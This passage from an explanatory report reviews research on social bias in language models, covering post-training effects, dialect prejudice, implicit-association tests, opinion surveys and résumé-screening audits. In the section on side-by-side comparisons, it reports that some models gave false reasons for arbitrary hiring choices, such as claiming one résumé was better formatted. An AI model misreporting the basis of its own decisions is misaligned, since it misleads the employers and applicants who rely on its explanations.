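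Post-training in effect increased the share of women across all jobs. The model's outputs then overrepresented women, compared with their actual share of American workers, in all but the most male-dominated jobs. But the base model's stereotypes about particular jobs persisted.

The example answers don't explain the shift. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and for most of the 15 occupations they mentioned men more often. Part of the jump from the base model may be an artefact of the prompt, which Gadhia and colleagues had to word differently because a base model can't follow instructions. But the later copies all had the same prompt, and the odds kept rising. When the prompt did state a gender, post-training made stories about men much more varied but had a much smaller effect on stories about women. This created a new difference between the sexes that can't be detected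 by counting how often women appear.

Post-training may remove an association or only hide it, and what researchers find depends heavily on how they ask. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. When asked directly whether "black" goes with guilt, weapons or other negative things, the base model agreed 49.6% of the time and the post-trained model 8.1%. When asked to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the base model matched "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time and the post-trained model 91.4%. Random matching would give 50%.

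Sun and colleagues argue that the post-trained model treats "black" as a colour unless the context is clearly about race, so its training against racism doesn't take effect. In a smaller version of the model, they replaced the internal representation of the two words with one taken from a sentence about race, and biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The explanation is plausible, but it makes the 91.4% figure harder to interpret. If the model is treating the words as colours, it may match "black" with "revolver" partly because revolvers are often black. When the researchers instead used names associated with Black and white people, the figure dropped to 38.5%, which leans against the stereotype. Names are much closer than colour words to the information a model gets from a CV.

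Weeber, Hinz and colleagues found a similar split in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). They asked 11 models and about 2,000 people to judge short descriptions, such as one of a prospective tenant. On a five-point scale, people rated trans men and trans women about 0.2 points lower than men who aren't trans, while most of the post-trained models rated trans women slightly higher. But the same models tended to pick the stereotyped option on a separate test whose questions don't contain enough information to answer.

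Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger a socially desirable response learned in post-training, but they didn't test this directly. They also conclude that post-training reduces stereotyping on the ambiguous questions, though their scores support this only for some models. The bias score fell by more than half in two Qwen models, stayed the same in the larger Llama and rose in Mistral and the smaller Llama. Comparisons with base models are unreliable because those models often fail to give a usable answer.

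Protection also seems uneven. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models refused 8.7% of fill-in-the-blank questions about caste when the description was negative and 1.0% when it was positive. A model that declines to call a low caste "polluted" may therefore still call a high caste "pure". The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security. The caste result doesn't depend on their headline claim that models resist stereotypes when asked directly, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that models chose the stereotyped option in 98% of the direct decisions they answered.

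Political leanings may behave in the same way. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and concludes that post-training made the model's answers more neutral but left its partisan structure intact. However, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces a model's implicit bias in some cases. Many current models routinely reason before answering, but most of the models in the other experiments did not.

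Post-training changes what models output, which matters to the people affected by a decision, and sometimes overcorrects to favor the previously disadvantaged group. The common claim that it only teaches models to hide their bias is therefore too strong. But the change often depends on an explicit cue, such as a named group or a question that looks like a bias test, so a developer who checks only direct questions will overestimate the improvement.

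### Do models freeze old attitudes?

Bender and colleagues also worried about what they called value-lock. Social movements change how people talk, but a model trained before the change keeps reproducing the older, less inclusive language. They gave the example of Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write about earlier cases. A model trained on the older Wikipedia would have missed these changes.

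The argument depended on retraining being rare, which is no longer true. Some value-lock remains, because a business can leave an old model in a product and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it indefinitely.

A new model can also learn from old text. OpenAI took GPT-3's web pages from 41 monthly collections between 2016 and 2019, and Dodge and colleagues found some pages in C4 that were 10 to 20 years old. If a corpus has equal amounts of text from each of the last ten years, and everyone adopts a new name for some group in the final year, the new name will account for only 10% of the uses. Unless the context indicates a date, a model at temperature 1 will produce the old name nine times in ten, and one that always picks the most likely word will never use the new name. Developers can correct this in post-training if they notice it. But more frequent training won't help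 a model learn about movements that hardly anyone writes about, a gap that Bender and colleagues also pointed out.

For the attitudes a model expresses openly, the bigger change since 2021 is that post-training can override what the model learned from its pretraining text. Gadhia and colleagues cite earlier research that found that training on example answers caused most of the shift in a model's expressed values, and later stages added little. Training on example answers costs far less than pretraining, so a developer can revise a model's stated views quickly and in any direction, and users often can't tell what has changed or why.

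## What do tests of stereotypes, dialects and opinions find?

A bias test gives a model many inputs that differ mainly in which group they indicate, then compares the outputs. An input may name the group or only hint at it through a dialect or a first name. Tests that name the group are the easiest to write, but developers train their models to handle such questions well, so most of the recent evidence comes from less direct tests.

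### The early benchmarks

The earliest tests examined word embeddings, which use a list of numbers to place each word at a point in space. Words that people use in similar contexts end up close together, and the line from "she" to "he" gives a rough gender direction. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 study in which "computer programmer" lay far towards the male end of that line and "homemaker" far towards the female end. Researchers then tried to remove the bias by deleting each word's position along the line. A 2019 study found that this mostly hid the bias, because words with the same stereotype still lay close to one another.

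The later benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs gave a model two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other, and recorded which version it assigned a higher probability. By this measure, an unbiased model would give the higher probability to the more stereotyped version half the time.

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and other colleagues checked the items in these two benchmarks and two similar ones. Some items didn't contain a recognisable stereotype, some pairs differed in more than the group mentioned, and others were ungrammatical. The share of items with none of the faults the researchers listed ranged from 0% to 58% across the four benchmarks. A change in a model's score could therefore reflect how it handled badly written sentences, so the benchmark results are now mainly of historical interest.

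The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, was more carefully made. It describes a situation, asks a question such as which of two people was bad at maths, and often leaves out the information needed to answer. The right response is then "not enough info". *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 chose this response 98% of the time. When scores are that high, the ambiguous questions can hardly distinguish one good model from another. The score also doesn't show whether the model lacks the stereotype or has learned how to answer this kind of question.

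### Judging people by their dialect

Linguists have long studied prejudice by playing recordings of different dialects and asking listeners what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method for text. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and inserted them into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then measured how probable the model considered each of a list of adjectives. For each adjective and pair of tweets, the comparison comes down to

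score = log(p₁ / p₂),

where p₁ is the adjective's probability after the African American English version and p₂ its probability after the standard one. If "lazy" has a probability of 3% after the first and 2% after the second, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A score of zero means that the dialect made no difference.

The team tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In GPT-2 and two other older model families, the five adjectives most strongly tied to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five that Americans chose for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the prompt named African Americans instead, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

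African American English also affected the models' simulated decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted the speaker in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For people already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court works like this, so the percentages are of little use for judging real trials, but the dialect should have made no difference.

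Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against unusual English did not fully explain the effect. Their best-known claim, that the models' stereotypes were worse than any ever recorded in people, is less secure, because the people were surveyed about a named group while the models responded to a dialect. A fair comparison would have shown people the same tweets.

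Larger models were more prejudiced against the dialect, although they understood it better. Training on human feedback, the main form of post-training at the time, made direct descriptions of Black people much more favourable. It had no clear effect on prejudice against the dialect, where scores rose slightly from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, but the rise could have been due to chance. The team's explanation is that developers knew about open racism and trained against it, but nobody had included examples that taught models to treat the two dialects alike.

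Two studies from 2026 tested newer models. One of them, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), measured the probabilities that ten open-weight models assigned to adjectives a landlord, neighbour or flatmate might use. On average, negative words were about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard American English, and about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. They were less probable after Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices. Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English indicate the same nationality, so the models were responding to more than nationality or race. Abdullah and Orji suggest that the other factor is prestige.

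These effects are small. As a control, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect text with trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue, and the dialects changed the scores only modestly more than these details did. Pidgin also made positive words more probable. The probability of describing a tenant as "reliable" rose by about 41%, while that of "unreliable" rose by only 11%. That looks more like erratic behaviour on unfamiliar text than a consistent bias against the speaker. The result for African American English is better evidence of prejudice, because negative words became more probable and positive words less probable.

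In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They favoured standard English when they saw one tweet at a time, and generally favoured it more strongly when they saw both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average gap between the two versions' ratings, measured relative to how much it varied from pair to pair, grew by 52%. Asking a model to rank job candidates is closer to showing it both versions together, so tests of one text at a time may understate the problem.

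The gaps were widest for traits such as articulation and incoherence, and close to zero for determination when the models rated tweets separately. A model that calls a tweet inarticulate is disparaging the dialect, but not necessarily judging the writer. Naming the dialect widened the gap in two of the three models when they compared tweets side by side, but narrowed it in Llama and DeepSeek when they saw one tweet at a time. The side-by-side result seems to contradict Hofmann's finding that models behave better when the group is explicit, but a dialect label isn't a racial label, and it may draw more attention to the difference from standard English.

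Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap on about half of the traits and widened it on others, and the improvements often disappeared in side-by-side comparisons.

### Associations in models that pass direct tests

The psychologists' Implicit Association Test asks people to sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Someone who is quicker when "women" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career" probably associates the two. Reaction times mean little for a language model, so Bai and colleagues gave models a shuffled list of words and had them write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. The score is

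share of family words given to Julia + share of career words given to Ben − 1.

If a model assigns Julia five of seven family words and Ben six of seven career words, the score is 5/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.57. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no overall lean.

Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family took versions of this test for 21 stereotypes, and on average showed a bias on all except the two involving Asian and Hispanic names. Race produced the strongest results. In one example, GPT-4 gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". On sexual orientation, the models were biased in favour of gay people.

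In a companion test of decisions, a model invented profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models usually followed the stereotype, though less consistently than in the word test, and they refused to make about 20% of the decisions. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, even though it rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people.

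Extreme scores on the word test are easy to misread because it offers no "neither" option. A model with a very slight lean that always acts on it will score 1, the same as a model with an overwhelming lean. The score reflects how consistently a model leans much more than how strongly, so GPT-4's perfect split can't show that it is more biased than people, whose scores come from reaction times. Psychologists still disagree about what the original test measures in people. Many now think it mainly reflects which words and groups people often encounter together, which is close to what a language model learns in pretraining.

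*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* repeated the word test in 2026 on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
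| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. The Claude row is stronger evidence because it compares one model with its reasoning switched on and off. The study also tested neutral words that people tend to use in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and reasoning didn't weaken those associations. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. It may instead give a model more opportunity to recognise a stereotype its developer trained it to avoid.

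Other repeats of these tests found less improvement. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, wrote medical versions of the tests and gave them to ten models. All ten showed bias on average, most strongly on race, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was not significantly less biased than its standard one. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

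Jia and colleagues also found that a model's associations predicted its decisions, but their paired tasks were very similar. In one pair, the model first assigns words including "confident" and "submissive" to Jeffery or Anna, then decides which of two surgeons with those names should take the "confident" role and which the "submissive" one. A correlation between such tasks shows that models are consistent, but it doesn't establish that the word test can predict how a hospital's software will treat patients.

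### Who appears when nobody specifies a group

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) had five leading models from 2023 write 500,000 short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. The prompts did not mention race, gender or sexual orientation. Half were neutral, such as a prompt about a student who excels in science, and half added a difference in power, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The researchers inferred race from the characters' first names, using the records of 27 million Florida voters. They weighted each name by the share of its bearers in each racial group. Since 88% of people called John are White, each John counted as 0.88 of a White character.

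They first measured a harm they called omission. In the neutral stories, between 71% and 84% of characters counted as White, depending on the model and setting, compared with about 59% of the American population. Non-binary characters appeared at about a tenth of their actual share. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

They measured subordination by comparing how often a group appeared in the weaker and the stronger role. These are the counts for some common names in the school stories:

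| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |

The models wrote 75,000 school stories with a star student and a struggling one, and Maria was the one struggling in about 18% of them. In one story by Claude 2.0, she has just moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language. When the researchers read a sample of stories for such stereotypes, the most common one for Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern characters was the permanent foreigner.

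The study's most quoted ratios should be interpreted with care. Shieh and colleagues report that Claude portrayed Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once, so a second star student called Juan would have halved the ratio. Models also reuse a small set of names. This accounts for the exceptions in the table, since every star student called Priya was generated by Google's PaLM 2. The count for Maria is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a tiny denominator.

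The stories clearly show how these models portrayed people, but the evidence that they harmed anyone is indirect because the team didn't study readers. That evidence relies partly on research into stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when reminded of a stereotype, and some large later studies haven't found that effect. The team also didn't compare the models with human writers. OLMo 3's tendency to write about women workers suggests that newer models may have different defaults.

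### Whose opinions do models give?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), gave nine models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. When the answers have a natural order, the measure of agreement is

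agreement = 1 − D / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and D is the average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a quarter of the public chooses each. A model that always strongly agrees is 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps away, an average of 1.5, so its agreement is 1 − 1.5/3, or 0.5.

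No model's answers matched those of the American public well. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people than the base models did, and they represented the views of people over 65 and widowed people poorly. They also tended to put nearly all the probability on one answer. One of them gave answers approving of President Biden more than 99% of the time, which doesn't resemble any large group of Americans.

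Later critics questioned whether such answers are opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put questions from a US census survey to dozens of models and found that many answers depended on an option's position or letter. When they shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers moved towards an even spread. In the example above, a model that picked at random would agree perfectly with the public. A model may therefore appear to represent whichever group is most evenly divided.

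Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), looked at a popular quiz that places people on a political map. Researchers usually had to force models to choose one of its four options. When not forced, the models gave different answers, and their answers also varied with small changes in wording. Few people ask an assistant to agree or disagree with a list of statements, so a quiz score is weak evidence about the answers users get.

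In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues had models describe about 4,000 political figures, rather than answer multiple-choice questions, and then rate how favourable each description was. The same model often rated people differently in Chinese and in English. Western and Chinese models differed in their ratings of people involved in geopolitical conflicts, and Western models differed from one another on matters such as inequality and inclusion.

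This design is closer to ordinary use, and its results are good evidence that a model's slant varies with the developer and the language, rather than all models sharing one political bias. The results can't show whether a developer intended the slant. It could come from differences in how Chinese and English texts describe many politicians, or from political instructions the model's owner gave it.

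### Worse or dearer service

Companies usually charge businesses for model use by the token, which is a piece of text. A token may be a whole common word in English but only part of a character in another script. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A business that pays one cent to process a page in English might pay 15 cents for the translation, and long documents would reach the model's length limit sooner. Developers can reduce the number of tokens a language needs. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported that a sample sentence in Gujarati needed 4.4 times fewer tokens than before.

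Quality also varies by language. According to OpenAI's 2023 report, GPT-4 scored 85.5% on a standard exam in English and 62% on a translation into Telugu, which has more than 80 million native speakers. OpenAI's later models narrowed such gaps, though less in languages with little text online, such as Yoruba.

Abdullah and Orji also found differences between varieties of English in perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. Perplexity averaged 71 for standard American English, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin and 243 for African American English. Across the four varieties they compared, they report a correlation of 0.92 between a variety's perplexity and its association with negative words. This suggests that unfamiliarity contributes to prejudice, but with only four data points, even a correlation that high could easily be chance.

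*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama model answered factual questions after reading a short biography of the user. The models were less accurate, refused more often and were more condescending when the biography described someone with weaker English, less education or a home outside the United States.

Haq and Saldías compared stating a user's identity with hinting at it through dialect. They had two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, complete 2,219 sentences on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, they almost never refused, but their answers were more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety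 training reacts mainly to explicit words about identity. That fits the other evidence, but the experiment used only one instruction for each dialect. The African American English instruction began with "Yo" and asked for help, while the plain version did neither, so friendliness may have had as much effect as dialect.

### Do the scores predict harm?

Some of these results depend on a few words in the prompt, so a developer can find a favourable test for almost any model and a critic can find an unfavourable one. Hofmann and Bai reduced this problem by using many wordings, which is one reason their results are more convincing than those from a single prompt.

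Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) also argue in *SHARP* that average scores hide large differences in models' rare but serious failures. They had 11 models answer 901 sensitive prompts and compared each model's average score with its score on the worst 5% of prompts. But both measures ranked the models in almost the same order, with only one neighbouring pair swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both, but it was also one of the three models that graded the answers. The prompts didn't require a useful answer, so a model could improve its score by refusing.

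Another problem is the choice of groups. Pew surveys Americans, and Shieh's categories follow the US census, which puts Black immigrants from Lagos in the same category as Black families who have lived in Alabama for two centuries. Abdullah and Orji found that African American English and Nigerian Pidgin evoked different stereotypes. When a possible neighbour wrote in Pidgin, the probability of the word "foreign" rose most, more than doubling. A test built around American stereotypes would miss this, and would also miss stereotypes about caste.

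Researchers also have to decide what counts as bias. One of the medical tests by Jia's team treats a model as biased if it calls Western medicine "effective" and traditional Chinese medicine "ineffective". That association may be partly prejudice, but it also partly reflects clinical evidence.

Anthis and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that none of the standard technical definitions of fairness can work for a general-purpose model, even with perfect measurements. One definition forbids a system from using sensitive information such as gender. A programmer can easily apply this to a loan formula by deleting a column, but ordinary text is full of references to gender, and models can often guess a person's gender from what they write. Deleting every reference to gender would also make a model worse at medicine.

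Other definitions require equal results for different groups. Whether a model meets them depends on the population, and a general-purpose model serves many populations and purposes at once. Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without. In one city, half of group A and half of group B have degrees, so the model recommends 40% of each group. In another, 70% of group A and 30% of group B have degrees, so the same model recommends 48% of A and 32% of B. To guarantee equal rates in every city, the model would have to ignore degrees and anything else that might be distributed unevenly between the groups.

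Under another definition, a result is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Anthis and colleagues object that rewriting a text in another dialect doesn't test this, because someone who had grown up in another group would differ in more than writing style. Hofmann's team anticipated part of this objection by also using unmatched tweets, in which African American and White users wrote about whatever they liked. The results were similar, although any difference found between unmatched tweets may come from their subjects as well as their dialect.

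The paper's title is stronger than its argument. The paper acknowledges that it has no mathematical proof, that someone may invent a better definition of fairness, and that it doesn't measure how far a model could meet the existing ones. A model that can't be fair everywhere can still be fairer than another. The argument is also much weaker when a company uses the model for one purpose. A bank that uses it to assess loans has a known set of applicants and decisions to compare, and regulators can test the bank's whole system.

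Anthis and colleagues recommend such tests for particular uses, and want developers to share data on how people use their models. They also suggest using other models to help write and grade the tests, because there are far too many uses for people to check by hand. Those models may have the same blind spots as the ones they grade, so people would still have to check a sample of their judgments.

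## Do language models treat people unequally in hiring and other decisions?

A model's results on word tests, such as whether it pairs "black" with "revolver", may not predict whether it treats Black job applicants fairly. Researchers can check this more directly by giving models applications to judge. They have done so mostly for hiring, where economists had already tested human employers this way for two decades.

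### Paired tests of human employers

A paired test compares two applications that are identical except for a marker of group membership, usually a name. If one group's applications do better over many pairs, the marker must be the reason. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Applicants with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with names like Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). The gap was only about 3 percentage points, because employers called back fewer than one applicant in ten.

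Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. Later researchers often use a lower figure, 1.6 percentage points, which comes from comparing people who applied to the same employer.

Results varied widely between companies, and a small number of companies accounted for much of the racial gap. Men and women did about equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average gap of zero can therefore hide substantial discrimination, including in tests on models.

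### Fourteen models, and a reversal

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted Kline's method to test 14 language models. The study used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each model played a hiring manager who saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer a phone interview.

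When both applicants in a pair get the same answer, they cancel out. The gap therefore depends only on the pairs with different answers:

gap = (pairs where only the White-named applicant got a yes − pairs where only the Black-named applicant did) / all pairs.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the two counts were 953 and 443. The gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, almost exactly the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers.

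None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two more leaned the same way, but so slightly that it could be chance when there are 14 models to test, and the other four had no significant gap. A test of gender on 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs each, gave a similar result. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the other twelve favoured women. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for half of the models:

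| Model | Released | White names minus Black names | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

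GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions resemble those of human employers less closely than they appear to. The model approved 91% of applicants, a rate no real employer could sustain. White names got only about 2% more callbacks than Black names, compared with 50% more in the 2004 experiment. But the model rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

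A model with a gap near zero may still have responded to the names. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8%, but the differences nearly balanced, with 871 pairs going one way and 904 the other. Some of these differences may be random, because models don't always repeat an answer exactly, but a model that rejects an applicant at random still treats that applicant badly.

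The study's biggest weakness is that its evidence of change over time depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues also used only one prompt, which gave the employer, job title, location and date but no job description. They switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, although reasoning reduces stereotyped associations in some models and many employers would leave it on. They suggest that post-training caused the reversal. This is consistent with OLMo 3, which wrote about women more often because of post-training, but they didn't compare any model with its base version.

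### Why other audits disagree

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because studies of the same model also disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

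Jiafu An and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and four newer models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, and summarised the results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). All five models gave women higher scores, although GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men in Gao's test. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Most of the other models also gave Black men lower scores.

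Differences of a third of a point on a 100-point scale matter to applicants close to the cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, Black men's chance of an interview would fall by 1.4 percentage points. A yes-or-no question reveals a slight preference only when an applicant is close to the model's own cut-off, and GPT-3.5-turbo's was so low that almost everyone passed. The scoring design may therefore have tested the model on strong applicants, and the yes-or-no design on the weakest.

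Averaging results for men and women can hide racial gaps. In the VoxDev figures, the average gap between Black and White applicants would be only about 0.07 points if there were equal numbers of men and women, because the higher scores for Black women nearly offset the lower ones for Black men. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model, averaged over both sexes, so some of their results could also hide a penalty for Black men.

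Some hiring software uses a language model only to turn each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, then picks the résumés whose numbers are closest to the job's. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models on more than 500 résumés and nine occupations. When they selected the top 10% of résumés for each job, résumés with White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests. When they compared White men's names directly with Black men's, the White men's names did better in every test.

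News reports and later papers often repeat the 85% figure, but it depends on which names the researchers chose. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black names, roughly in line with the two groups' shares of the population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent preference for White names was therefore a preference for common ones. A real applicant with a rare name would still be at a disadvantage, but the remedy would be different, since a developer would have to correct how the model handles any unusual name. These models also had training aimed mainly at matching texts, so they may have missed much of the post-training that changed how chat models treat different groups.

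The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models treat candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The models gave women lower ratings when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and gave candidates who weren't White lower ratings when it mentioned a "seamless cultural fit". A model like this could steer people away from jobs before they apply, which a test of résumés would not detect. However, the prompts stated each candidate's gender or race, and the researchers found that these labels were the main cause of the lower ratings. Larger models usually show less bias when a prompt names the group, so the result may not extend to them.

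### Side-by-side comparisons

Many employers want a ranking, so several research teams have shown models two or more applicants at once. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs and swapped the genders within each pair. Nearly all the models favored women.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between equally qualified applicants. The models were least likely to choose White men, although GPT-5 chose almost evenly. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with a false reason, such as claiming that one résumé was better formatted when the two had similar formatting.

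Castleman and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise the better applicant, which most bias audits don't do. They added or removed qualifications so that one résumé was clearly stronger. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 chose correctly at least 98% of the time. When they differed by one, it was right in 83% to 90% of cases, depending on which model had written the résumés, while Llama 3.3 70B was right in only 44% to 50%. Most of these mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less damage if a person then looks at both applicants. But where many applicants are close in quality, a model's ordinary errors could deny interviews to far more of them than a one-point racial gap would.

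A résumé's position in the list can affect a model's choice more than the candidate's race or gender. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If a study compares names without balancing the order, a preference for the second résumé could therefore look like a preference based on race or gender.

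### Beyond American names

Most audits use American names and résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Japanese, using résumés in Japan's standard format. Women hold only about 11% of managerial jobs in Japan, so models that simply reproduced the local pattern would probably have favoured men, at least for senior posts.

Women scored 0.16 points higher on average on a 10-point scale. Of the five models, all but Llama 3.3 70B significantly favoured women. The preference for women was strongest for secretaries and weakest for nurses, both traditionally female jobs, so it didn't simply follow gender stereotypes about jobs. The experiment isn't wholly independent of the Western ones, because the researchers converted its résumés from the collection used in *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024). *JobFair* found that seven of ten models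 were biased against men in at least one industry.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also found that telling the models to ignore names and gender made no meaningful difference overall, whereas deleting the name removed nearly all of the effect. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when a placeholder replaced the name. Deleting names may also work less well on ordinary résumés, which often reveal gender through clubs, schools or parental leave.

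In India, surnames can indicate caste. Roy and colleagues compared surnames from officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames on résumés for 14 jobs, and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. Individual cases still varied widely. DeepSeek gave one surgeon 30 points under a disadvantaged-group surname and 70 under another, while Nemotron gave a lawyer 78 under a surname the team classed as disadvantaged and 55 under a different one. The team picked these examples afterwards, so they are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias. Roy and colleagues also describe two other Indian studies. One found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and the other found no significant effect of gender, caste or region.

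### Lending, medicine and aid

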